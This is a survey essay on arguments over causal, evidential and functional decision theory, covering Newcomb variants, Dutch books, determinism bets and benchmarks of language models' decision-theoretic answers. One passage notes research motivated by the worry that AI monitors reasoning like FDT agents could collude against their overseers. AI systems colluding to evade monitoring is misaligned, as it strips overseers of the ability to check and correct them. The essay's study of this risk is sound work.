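Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a better argument against causal decision theory (CDT) than "Why ain'cha rich?", the objection that two-boxers in Newcomb's problem end up with less money than one-boxers. Those two-boxers still don't lose anything, because they expect box B to be empty and so would never pay more than $1,000 to play. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, describes a case in which a CDT agent hands over money although he could have walked away.

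A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both of them think her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and he has no way of choosing at random that she cannot foresee. Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she was wrong, so on average he gets

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

An EDT agent does this sum and keeps his dollar. A CDT agent instead asks how likely each box is to be full before he treats his own choice as evidence. Suppose he gives probability *p*₁ to her having predicted box 1, *p*₂ to box 2 and *p*₀ to neither. Box 1 is then full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Buying that box looks worth at least

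0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys a box, whatever he believes about the prediction. Once he has paid, he knows which box he chose and agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

When Oesterheld announced the paper on the forums, a reader objected that a CDT agent would expect to lose money and so would decline to buy. Oesterheld answered that this is not how CDT works. The expected loss comes from treating the purchase as evidence about the box, which a CDT agent does not do when choosing.

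The case resembles Death in Damascus and is even closer to one that the philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published in 2017, though neither of those was designed to cost the agent money. Several people independently found similar arguments. Stuart Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario on the forum, Abram Demski had described another way of taking money from CDT agents, and the academic philosophers Arif Ahmed and Spencer had each made related arguments.

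### Paying to avoid your own choice

A causal decision theorist can object that the buyer loses only "in expectation", and that the two theories disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extended the case into a Dutch book, a series of offers that guarantees a loss for anyone who accepts them.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel Tuesday's offer if he pays her $0.20. She hasn't tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

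On Monday, the CDT buyer thinks about his Tuesday purchase as an outside observer would. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. Paying $0.20 is better, so he pays. This guarantees a loss of $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the loss results from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

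Causal decision theorists have often faced the charge that their theory gives different advice at different times. In Newcomb's problem, they reply that you lose your influence over box B once the predictor has studied you. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The only change is that the buyer forecasts the purchase on Monday and chooses it on Tuesday. This makes their argument harder to answer than Yudkowsky's argument about binding.

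### Ways out for the buyer

The seller only has to predict the buyer's choice slightly better than chance to profit on average. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box he will buy, and puts $2.10 in the other. He thinks at least one box has at least a 50% chance of being full, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 by buying it. But the box he buys is full only 45% of the time, so he loses an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

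A buyer could do better by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict, but CDT never requires him to, because the causal expected value of tossing it is at best equal to that of picking a box. If the seller can see him toss a coin, she can also discourage it by emptying both boxes when he does. A CDT agent will then not toss the coin and is back in the original case.

A causal decision theorist might reply that causal decision theory (CDT) was never meant for such situations. That reply is awkward for someone who uses Newcomb's problem to argue for CDT, because the situations are so similar to it.

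Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider changing CDT itself. Requiring acts to be ratifiable does not help, because none of the options is ratifiable. If the buyer has decided on one box, the other looks better, and if he has decided on neither, both are probably full, so buying one looks better.

Another change has the agent follow the policy he would have bound himself to earlier, much as in Meacham's cohesive decision theory. This prevents the certain loss, because declining both offers is better than paying to cancel. It doesn't help the buyer who faces only Tuesday's offer and has no earlier decision to look back to. It can also make irrelevant events matter. Suppose you decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans your brain on Friday, and you face Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the rule is to do what you would have bound yourself to do before your first decision,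 you should take one box, but only because you had a decision to make about a peppermint before the scan.

Imprecise probabilities work better. The buyer might use several sets of probabilities, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is. If he judges each act by the set that is worst for it, he buys nothing. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on every set.

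Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That description is fair if "orthodox" means maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. But their own last suggestion shows that a philosopher could drop that requirement and still two-box. The case also doesn't help anyone choose between EDT and FDT, since an agent following either theory would buy nothing.

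### A wager on evidential decision theory

Oesterheld also co-wrote "The Evidentialist's Wager" (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues 2021), which argues that an altruist who is unsure between CDT and EDT should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct. It appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy* a year after "Cheating Death in Damascus".

"The Evidentialist's Wager" has authors from both groups. When it came out as a working paper in 2019, MacAskill was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Carl Shulman at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Aron Vallinder at the Forethought Foundation, Oesterheld at Duke and Johannes Treutlein at the Technical University of Berlin. MacAskill published his critique of FDT the same year. According to a footnote in the paper, he came up with its central argument, and Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein had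 each discovered it independently.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. With a 99% reliable predictor, the EDT sums are:

One box: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

Taking one box is therefore better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT. Suppose you are 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and you weight each difference by your confidence in the theory. Taking both boxes then scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and taking one scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088, so you should take both.

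The calculation changes if many other people reason roughly as you do and face similar choices, because your taking one box is then evidence that they will take one box too. An EDT agent who cares about everyone counts the lives this would save, whereas a CDT agent ignores them because she does not affect those people's choices. To outweigh 99% confidence in CDT, the stakes under EDT must be 11.25 times as large as they are for your choice alone. If your choice raises each person's probability of taking one box by just one percentage point, each person adds 0.088 expected lives saved, and MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 such people are enough. They cite an estimate that Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. The argument does not apply to a selfish person, who does not care about benefits to strangers.

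Comparing stakes across theories requires a common scale, which moral philosophers have trouble finding when they compare, say, a theory about consequences with one about duties. MacAskill and colleagues think a common scale is easier to find for CDT and EDT, because the two theories can assign the same value to each outcome and differ only in which probabilities they use. Where the values do not come from morality, MacAskill and colleagues construct them with Joyce's representation theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had also borrowed.

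They deny that this scale always favours EDT. In one case, you can win $10,000 or $20,000 for charity, while your evil twin plays for half as much and gives any winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Two-boxing is still $10,000 better under CDT. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing falls from $9,600 to $4,800, because your twin does whatever you do.

Some people might also tend to do the opposite of what you do. If there were exactly as many of them as people like you, the extra evidence would cancel out, but that would be a remarkable coincidence. If there were more of them, EDT would recommend taking both boxes, and so would the wager.

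The argument's weakest premise is that you should hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues defend it with several examples. In one, a book arrives from the year 10,000 with a completely convincing proof of the correct theory, and reading it costs $5. Under both theories, you should save the $5 and choose now, because each already implies which choice is right. But with so many lives at stake, not paying seems reckless. So there seems to be a sense of "ought" that takes account of your uncertainty about the theories.

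But if you should be uncertain about decision theories, you should presumably also be uncertain about how to weigh them, about how to weigh those ways of weighing, and so on without end. You could instead follow the theory you find most likely, without hedging, and they concede that you cannot be certain this is wrong. They call the regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution, so they defend only the claim that if you should hedge, you should generally follow EDT.

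The size of the stakes is a further reason for caution. In an infinite universe, on their method for comparing infinite outcomes, any nonzero confidence in EDT is enough for hedging to favor it. A causal decision theorist may reasonably take this as evidence that the hedging is flawed. They also acknowledge a drawback of the method. It can rank two worlds differently just because people are in different places, even if the same people are equally well off in both.

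The wager applies to FDT too, since an FDT agent also takes account of people who decide as she does. A philosopher who gives FDT a small chance of being right therefore has some reason to act on it even if she isn't persuaded by it.

### A graph with the decision rule in it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, examine which features of FDT produce which verdicts. Matt MacDermott and Francesco Belardinelli were at Imperial College London, and Tom Everitt was at Google DeepMind. They were motivated by a possible problem with some AI safety proposals, which have several systems monitor one another and rely on them not to cooperate. Systems that reason like FDT agents might collude against their overseers.

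Their starting point is Pearl's graphs, with one node each for the agent's decision *D*, the prediction *P* and her payoff *U*. To each they add a second node for the mechanism that sets its value. The mechanism behind her decision, written D̃, is her decision rule, which says what she would do for every observation she might make. The predictor studies this rule, so an arrow runs from D̃ to the mechanism behind the prediction, P̃. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the arrows are:

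D̃ → D → U

D̃ → P̃ → P → U

P → D

The last arrow is there because she sees whether box B is full before she chooses. The theories then differ in which node the agent sets or conditions on:

EDT: E(U | D = d, P = p)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), P = p)

FDT: E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

Suppose she sees that box B is full, and so knows the prediction *P*. Under EDT, only the arrow from *D* to *U* then matters, because her decision gives her no further evidence about *P*. Without seeing the box, she would treat her decision as evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction and the money. Under CDT, setting *D* cuts its link to the rule, which leaves the same arrow. Both agents compare $1,001,000 for two boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and take both.

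The FDT agent sets the rule and does not condition on what she sees, so her choice reaches *U* along both paths. There are four rules to choose from. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about what she would do on seeing a full box, they pay on average:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
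| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

She adopts the first rule, so she leaves the visible $1,000 behind. To reach this result, she must choose the rule without conditioning on the box being full. Otherwise only the rule's instruction for full boxes would matter, and she would pick a rule that tells her to take both boxes.

A CDT agent who chose a rule in this updateless way would also take one box, because her rule physically affects the prediction in this graph. So FDT's verdict here comes from updatelessness and not from its special notion of dependence. That notion matters in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two programs have the same source code. If changing your rule means changing how your own copy of the code runs, your twin is unaffected and you should defect. If it means changing what the code does wherever it runs, your twin changes too and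 you should cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion physical and the second logical. Combining each way of calculating with updating or not updating gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | Take one | Take both | Cooperate |
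| EDT without updating | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |
| CDT without updating | Take one | Take one | Defect |
| FDT | Take one | Take one | Cooperate |

As far as they knew, nobody had published a version of FDT that updates, though it resembles a proposal by Spohn. EDT without updating gives the same answers as FDT in all three problems. They think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion, and that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

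EDT also has a practical advantage, because an EDT agent can learn what she needs by watching similar agents make the same decision. A CDT agent needs something like a randomised trial, in which someone assigns acts to agents in a way the predictor cannot foresee. FDT still lacks any such method, as Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted. The graphs show exactly where the missing information is needed but do not supply it.

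MacDermott and colleagues do clear up a difficulty with the transparent boxes. Suppose the predictor fills box B whenever she predicts that the agent will take only that box, without specifying what the agent sees. An agent who follows the fourth rule, taking both boxes when B is full and only B when it is empty, will prove every prediction wrong, so the predictor cannot be reliable. Meacham dealt with this by excluding such strategies. In the graph, the prediction and the decision would depend on each other, forming a loop, which these graphs cannot contain. MacDermott and colleagues propose that predictions should always depend on the agent's rule rather than the decision, which removes the loop without excluding any strategy.

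### Newcomb's problem for language models

In 2024 Oesterheld and co-authors released a set of Newcomb-like questions for language models, now called DTBench. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of three tests of how well models reason about questions that experiments cannot settle. Four of the 2026 paper's six authors were at Redwood Research and two at Anthropic.

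DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Emery Cooper checked all the answers to the 407 capability questions, which test whether a model understands the theories and what follows from them. The other 130 ask about attitudes, such as what to do in Newcomb's problem, and have no agreed answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes examples of both kinds. A capability question asks whether Alice should buy a sleep mask before she plays the game with transparent boxes, which recalls the blindfold that Yudkowsky and Soares said an EDT agent would pay for. An attitude question asks what to do in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy that moves second without seeing the first move.

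In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI. By then the leading models could identify what each theory recommends almost without error, so the attitude questions had become more informative than the capability questions.

On those questions, more capable models more often give the EDT answer rather than the CDT answer. The benchmark's developers report a correlation of 0.8 across all the models they tested, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. General capability still predicted more evidential answers when they compared models that understood a given scenario equally well, which is evidence against the explanation that all models lean towards EDT and the better ones just apply it more accurately.

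"EDT" is a loose label here, because EDT and FDT agree on most of the questions. Leaving out questions with a confounding factor, Cooper found 17 cases where Claude Opus 4.7 departed from the EDT answer. In 13 of them EDT and FDT agree, so the model was not choosing FDT over EDT. When researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol directly which decision theory is correct, each named FDT in all 100 samples.

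Informal tests have given similar results. In June 2025 a forum member found that every model they tried took one box in Newcomb's problem. In a follow-up in early 2026, all the models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, reportedly took one box and also smoked in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky designed TDT to give both answers.

None of this is much evidence about which theory is true. The models were probably trained on a great deal of LessWrong, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. In another test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, and one box when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think for itself.

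Training can also move a model towards CDT. In 2026 researchers trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player scored 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The model answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. If 12 of the 16 cooperated, for example, each cooperator would score about 0.47 and each defector 1.6. The training rewarded answers that scored above their group's average, so it favoured defection, even though every answer would have scored 1 if all 16 had cooperated. Dai's CDT agents gain in the same way when they are a minority among cooperative UDT agents.

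The change carried over to abstract questions. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and 2 moved the other way. One reader who favours FDT thought FDT should probably recommend defecting in this set-up too. The researchers had designed the training to make the effect easy to observe, and they had no estimate of how large it would be when training commercial models.

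## Who cites whom in journals, reference works and meetings

Several philosophers who have written about FDT had a particular reason to read about it. Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* as a journal referee, Levinstein had co-written *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Greene had comments from Soares and Levinstein, and Kocurek already worked on counterpossibles. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill could name only one public discussion of the theory by an academic decision theorist.

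Other philosophers seem to make little or no use of alignment work, judging by a few reference lists. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* and Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* cite none. Fusco lists "Cheating Death in Damascus" in a footnote, as one of five works on unstable choices. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, cites Yudkowsky and Soares as well as Oesterheld and Conitzer, but concludes that CDT gives the right answer in every version of Newcomb's problem. These four papers were picked by hand, so they don't show how common each practice is among philosophers and others.

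At a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in September 2013, a philosopher developed the idea of classifying decision theories by the point at which they have the agent intervene. The philosopher presented it in May 2015 at a Cambridge workshop on self-prediction in decision theory and AI, then published it in the journal *Synthese*, citing both TDT and FDT.

### Betting on the past and the laws of nature

Fusco and Kment both wrote about a dispute over CDT and determinism that has continued in philosophy journals since 2013. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including what you choose. McNamara (2024) explains in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* why this is a problem for CDT. CDT relies on claims about what would have happened if you had chosen differently. Under determinism, if you had chosen differently, either the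 distant past would have been different or something would have broken the laws.

Arif Ahmed turned this into a bet, and Kment presents it with payoffs. You are certain that determinism is true, and you can raise your arm or keep it down. The bet is on the statement that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together make it necessary that you keep your arm down.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
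|---|---|---|
| You raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| You keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You can't affect the past or the laws, so CDT gives the statement the same probability *p* whatever you do:

Raise: *p* × $10 − (1 − *p*) × $1 = $11*p* − $1

Keep down: *p* × $1 − (1 − *p*) × $10 = $11*p* − $10

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead for every *p*. But the statement is true exactly when you keep your arm down, so you are certain to lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you don't. EDT recommends keeping it down, and Ahmed and Kment agree. Kment sees raising your arm as much like betting that you are not making that very bet.

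The payoffs work as they do in Newcomb's problem, but the past and the laws of nature take the place of the predictor. A causal decision theorist can accept the loss here too, but can't blame it on someone who chose to reward irrationality.

Another of Ahmed's bets is harder to dismiss. You are highly confident that a deterministic principle is a law of nature. You may assert it or deny it, and you care only about saying something true. Obviously you should assert it, at least in a straightforward version of the case. But on Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, if you had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before your act, and then a small miracle would have broken the laws. Suppose the principle is true and you assert it. If you had denied it, the same past would have led to a different act, which the principle rules out. The principle would then have been false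 and your denial true. So CDT never ranks asserting the principle above denying it.

Some philosophers hold instead that the laws would have stayed the same and the past would have been slightly different. On that view, CDT gets both bets right. Kment answers by rewording the arm bet to be about yesterday's actual state and whatever the laws happen to be. With the new wording, CDT again implies that you should raise your arm.

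In 2022 Adam Elga published a proof that the trouble does not depend on any particular theory of counterfactuals. Fusco explains it with two problems in which you are confident in a deterministic theory, D, and either raise your hand or don't. In the betting problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and not raising it wins the same prize if D is false, so it seems you should raise it. For the second problem, a Newcomb problem, let H be the statement that the universe began in a way that, under D, leads to you raising your hand. You get a large prize if H is true and a small extra prize for not raising your hand, so under CDT you should not raise it.

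Suppose first that you raise your hand. D can then be true only if H is. Let *a* be the probability that D and H are both true, and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. Now suppose that you don't raise it, so that D and H can't both be true. Let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false, and *f* the probability that both are false. The two choices then require:

Raising your hand in the betting problem: *a* > *d* + *f*

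Not raising it in the Newcomb problem, however small the extra prize: *a* + *b* ≤ *d*

Together these give *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, so *b* + *f* would have to be negative, which is impossible for probabilities. Therefore, no way of supposing an act lets an agent both bet on the laws and take both boxes.

Fusco replies that the proof assumes the agent uses the same probabilities in both problems, but deliberation changes them. In her example, you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she foresaw that you would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she foresaw that you would go. If you start out 75% confident that you will stay, the expected value of staying is $7.50 and that of going is $3.75. Staying looks even better as you become more confident that you will stay. Suppose instead that a different predictor put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw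 that you would stay, and that $5 is waiting for you in Secaucus. This is a Newcomb problem, and CDT recommends going to Secaucus. A CDT agent with the same starting beliefs in both problems can stay in one and go in the other, because her beliefs have changed by the time she acts.

This is a good answer to the proof. But it doesn't help with Ahmed's arm bet, because on Lewis's theory raising your arm looks $9 better at every stage of deliberation.

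James Joyce answered Ahmed differently in a 2016 review. If the laws settle what you will do, only one act is possible for you, and you are not really making a decision. You should therefore consider only the possibility that the laws leave the matter open, and there the dominance argument for CDT holds. Kment objects with a bet on determinism itself:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
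|---|---|---|
| You bet on it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You bet against it | −$1,000,000 | $1 |

Suppose you are almost certain that determinism is true. If you ignore that possibility because it would leave you with no real decision, you will bet against determinism for the sake of $1, which seems a very bad bet.

*Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) keeps CDT's counterfactuals but has the agent disregard some of them. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends the view that all counterpossibles are true.) You could raise your arm and win Ahmed's bet only if the laws were broken, so you should disregard that outcome. Raising your arm is then worth −$1 and keeping it down is worth $1.

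Kment's counterexample adds a coin that someone tossed yesterday, with a 40% chance of heads. Raising your arm wins $1 if either the coin landed heads or the past and the laws require you to keep your arm down. Keeping it down wins $1 if the coin landed tails and the past and the laws require you to keep it down. You could now win or lose with either act without any breach of the laws, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule excludes nothing, and the expected payoff is $0.40 higher for raising your arm. Yet people who raise their arms win 40% of the time, and people who keep them down win 60%.

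Kment's own theory mixes EDT and CDT. You evaluate each act by EDT on the assumption that facts you can't affect settle what you will do, and by CDT on the assumption that they don't. You then average the results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. This gives the intuitive answer to Ahmed's bets, but its answers differ from CDT's in some kinds of Newcomb case, so Kment has to restrict the dominance principle.

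### The same problems without the citations

Yudkowsky and Soares last revised their paper in 2018, after Ahmed published his bets but before Elga's proof. None of its ten sections is devoted to determinism. They may have missed an opportunity, because the arm bet seems to favour FDT. Whether yesterday's state of the universe leads to a raised arm depends partly on what the agent's decision function outputs. She should expect to lose $1 if she supposes that it outputs "raise" and to win $1 if she supposes that it outputs "keep it down".

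But she would be supposing that the past, the laws and the function stay the same while the output changes, which is impossible. Kment says that Sandgren and Williamson later considered a proposal by Daniel Nolan, who also introduced the ranking that puts possible worlds ahead of impossible ones. Under this proposal, when you suppose a different act, you keep both the past and the laws fixed, even if together they rule the act out. The agent then has to reason about an impossible world, as an FDT agent does.

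Gallow discusses a case similar to another problem from alignment research, in which a program must choose between $5 and $10. In Gallow's case, you can take $1 or $100, and an oracle who sees the future has told you that you will take the $100. Gallow uses the case to test Reuben Stern's theory, under which you hold such foreknowledge fixed while you suppose each act. To evaluate taking the $1, you must therefore suppose both that you take only the $1 and that you take only the $100.

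One possible solution is to make the suppositions in order, so that supposing you take the $1 cancels the earlier supposition that you take the $100. But if you also hold fixed what follows from the prophecy, you will be $100 richer in ten minutes whichever you take, and the theory permits you to take the $1. The same happens if the oracle tells you only that you will be $100 richer. The program in Demski and Garrabrant's example learns about its choice from a proof instead of an oracle, but in both cases knowing the choice in advance makes the estimate of the alternative unreliable.

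Gallow also gives an argument that defenders of FDT would need to answer. Two boxes each hold $100 if a predictor foresaw that you would take the left one, and $10 if she foresaw that you would take the right one. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right, and an FDT agent would presumably do the same if the predictor had modelled its decision function. A friend who could see into the boxes would think the payment pointless, because both hold the same amount. According to Gallow, we confuse control over what we should believe about the boxes with control over what is in them.

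In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden argues that you should evaluate an act by what would happen if you performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. What would happen can differ from what the act causes when an outcome has more causes than it needs, because the act can then cause something that would have happened anyway. Gallow replied that this view is not a rival to CDT. In FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares also separate what would happen from what an act causes, but they do so to let a prediction depend on a choice.

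A philosopher would have had trouble finding all these parallels. The workshop version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as the product of "largely unpublished" dialogue among several people. Alignment researchers could more easily find philosophers' work to cite, but they used it mostly to build and motivate a new theory and took little part in disputes about how to repair CDT.

### Newcomb's problem with a realistic predictor

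Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus because people don't picture the problem concretely. In Neal's version, the predictor sorts people into categories using facts such as age, school grades and birthplace, then predicts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen before. The predictor needs to be right only often enough for EDT to recommend taking one box. Neal hopes everyone will agree that you should take both boxes in this version.

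Many defenders of FDT would agree, at least if the predictor uses only features unrelated to how you decide. They said so in response to MacAskill's example of a predictor who goes by nationality. This part of Neal's argument therefore counts more against EDT than against FDT.

Neal makes the case for two boxes clearer by removing the individual prediction. In the "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the opaque box is full if more than half of a population are one-boxers. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 90% or 10%, think the two equally likely, and regard yourself as typical. If you take one box, it is then 90% likely to be full. EDT values one box at $900,000 and two at $101,000. But everyone in the population finds the same thing in the opaque box, and those who take both leave with $1,000 more, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection doesn't work against them.

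Neal thinks that a realistic Prisoner's Dilemma is like this too. Alice and Sue are embezzlers from the same population, and Alice knows nothing else about how Sue will decide. If Alice cooperates, that is some evidence that people like her cooperate, and so that Sue will. Under EDT, with the usual prizes, Alice should cooperate unless she already has knowledge equivalent to about 1,000 observations of such people, split evenly between cooperating and defecting. Neal says she should defect, since her choice has no effect on Sue's. He thinks this seems wrong because our moral intuition conflicts with the assumption that Alice is completely selfish.

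His voting example is a good counterexample to EDT. You support the liberal candidate, but you are conscientious, and most conscientious people support the conservative. You know little about how many of them will vote. Your voting would be evidence that other conscientious people will vote too, which is bad news for your candidate. Under EDT, you should therefore stay at home, however little trouble voting would be.

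Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor could succeed only by simulating your thoughts in detail. If a simulated mind can be conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real person or the simulation. If you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the $1,000,000 in it. If you think the two possibilities are equally likely and care about the real person's money in either case, CDT favors one-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

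Forum members had used the same idea to defend FDT in the blackmail and bomb cases. Dai's reservation about selfish simulations applies here too. In a related problem, Neal avoids that reservation by assuming that the simulated person gets whatever the real one gets.

The related problem is Ahmed's "Newcomb insurance". The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

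| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right 80% of the time, then once you have taken your boxes, both EDT and CDT recommend betting that she was right, which is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5. But whichever boxes you took, another plan would have paid $50 more whatever she had predicted. Two-boxers like to tell one-boxers that they could have done better, and Ahmed uses the case to show that someone could say the same to a follower of CDT.

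Neal replies that no realistic predictor could create this problem. A CDT agent who compares whole plans keeps changing her mind. When she leans towards taking both boxes, she expects that the predictor foresaw this, so taking one box looks better. When she leans towards taking one, the reverse happens. Her final choice depends on small accidents of timing, so a predictor who relies on categories could not guess it correctly 80% of the time. A predictor who simulated her could, but Neal argues that CDT and EDT would then recommend the same sensible choice.

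The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case can't settle on a box either, but their seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. Even if Neal is right about the insurance problem, a seller who can't simulate minds might still make money from a follower of CDT.
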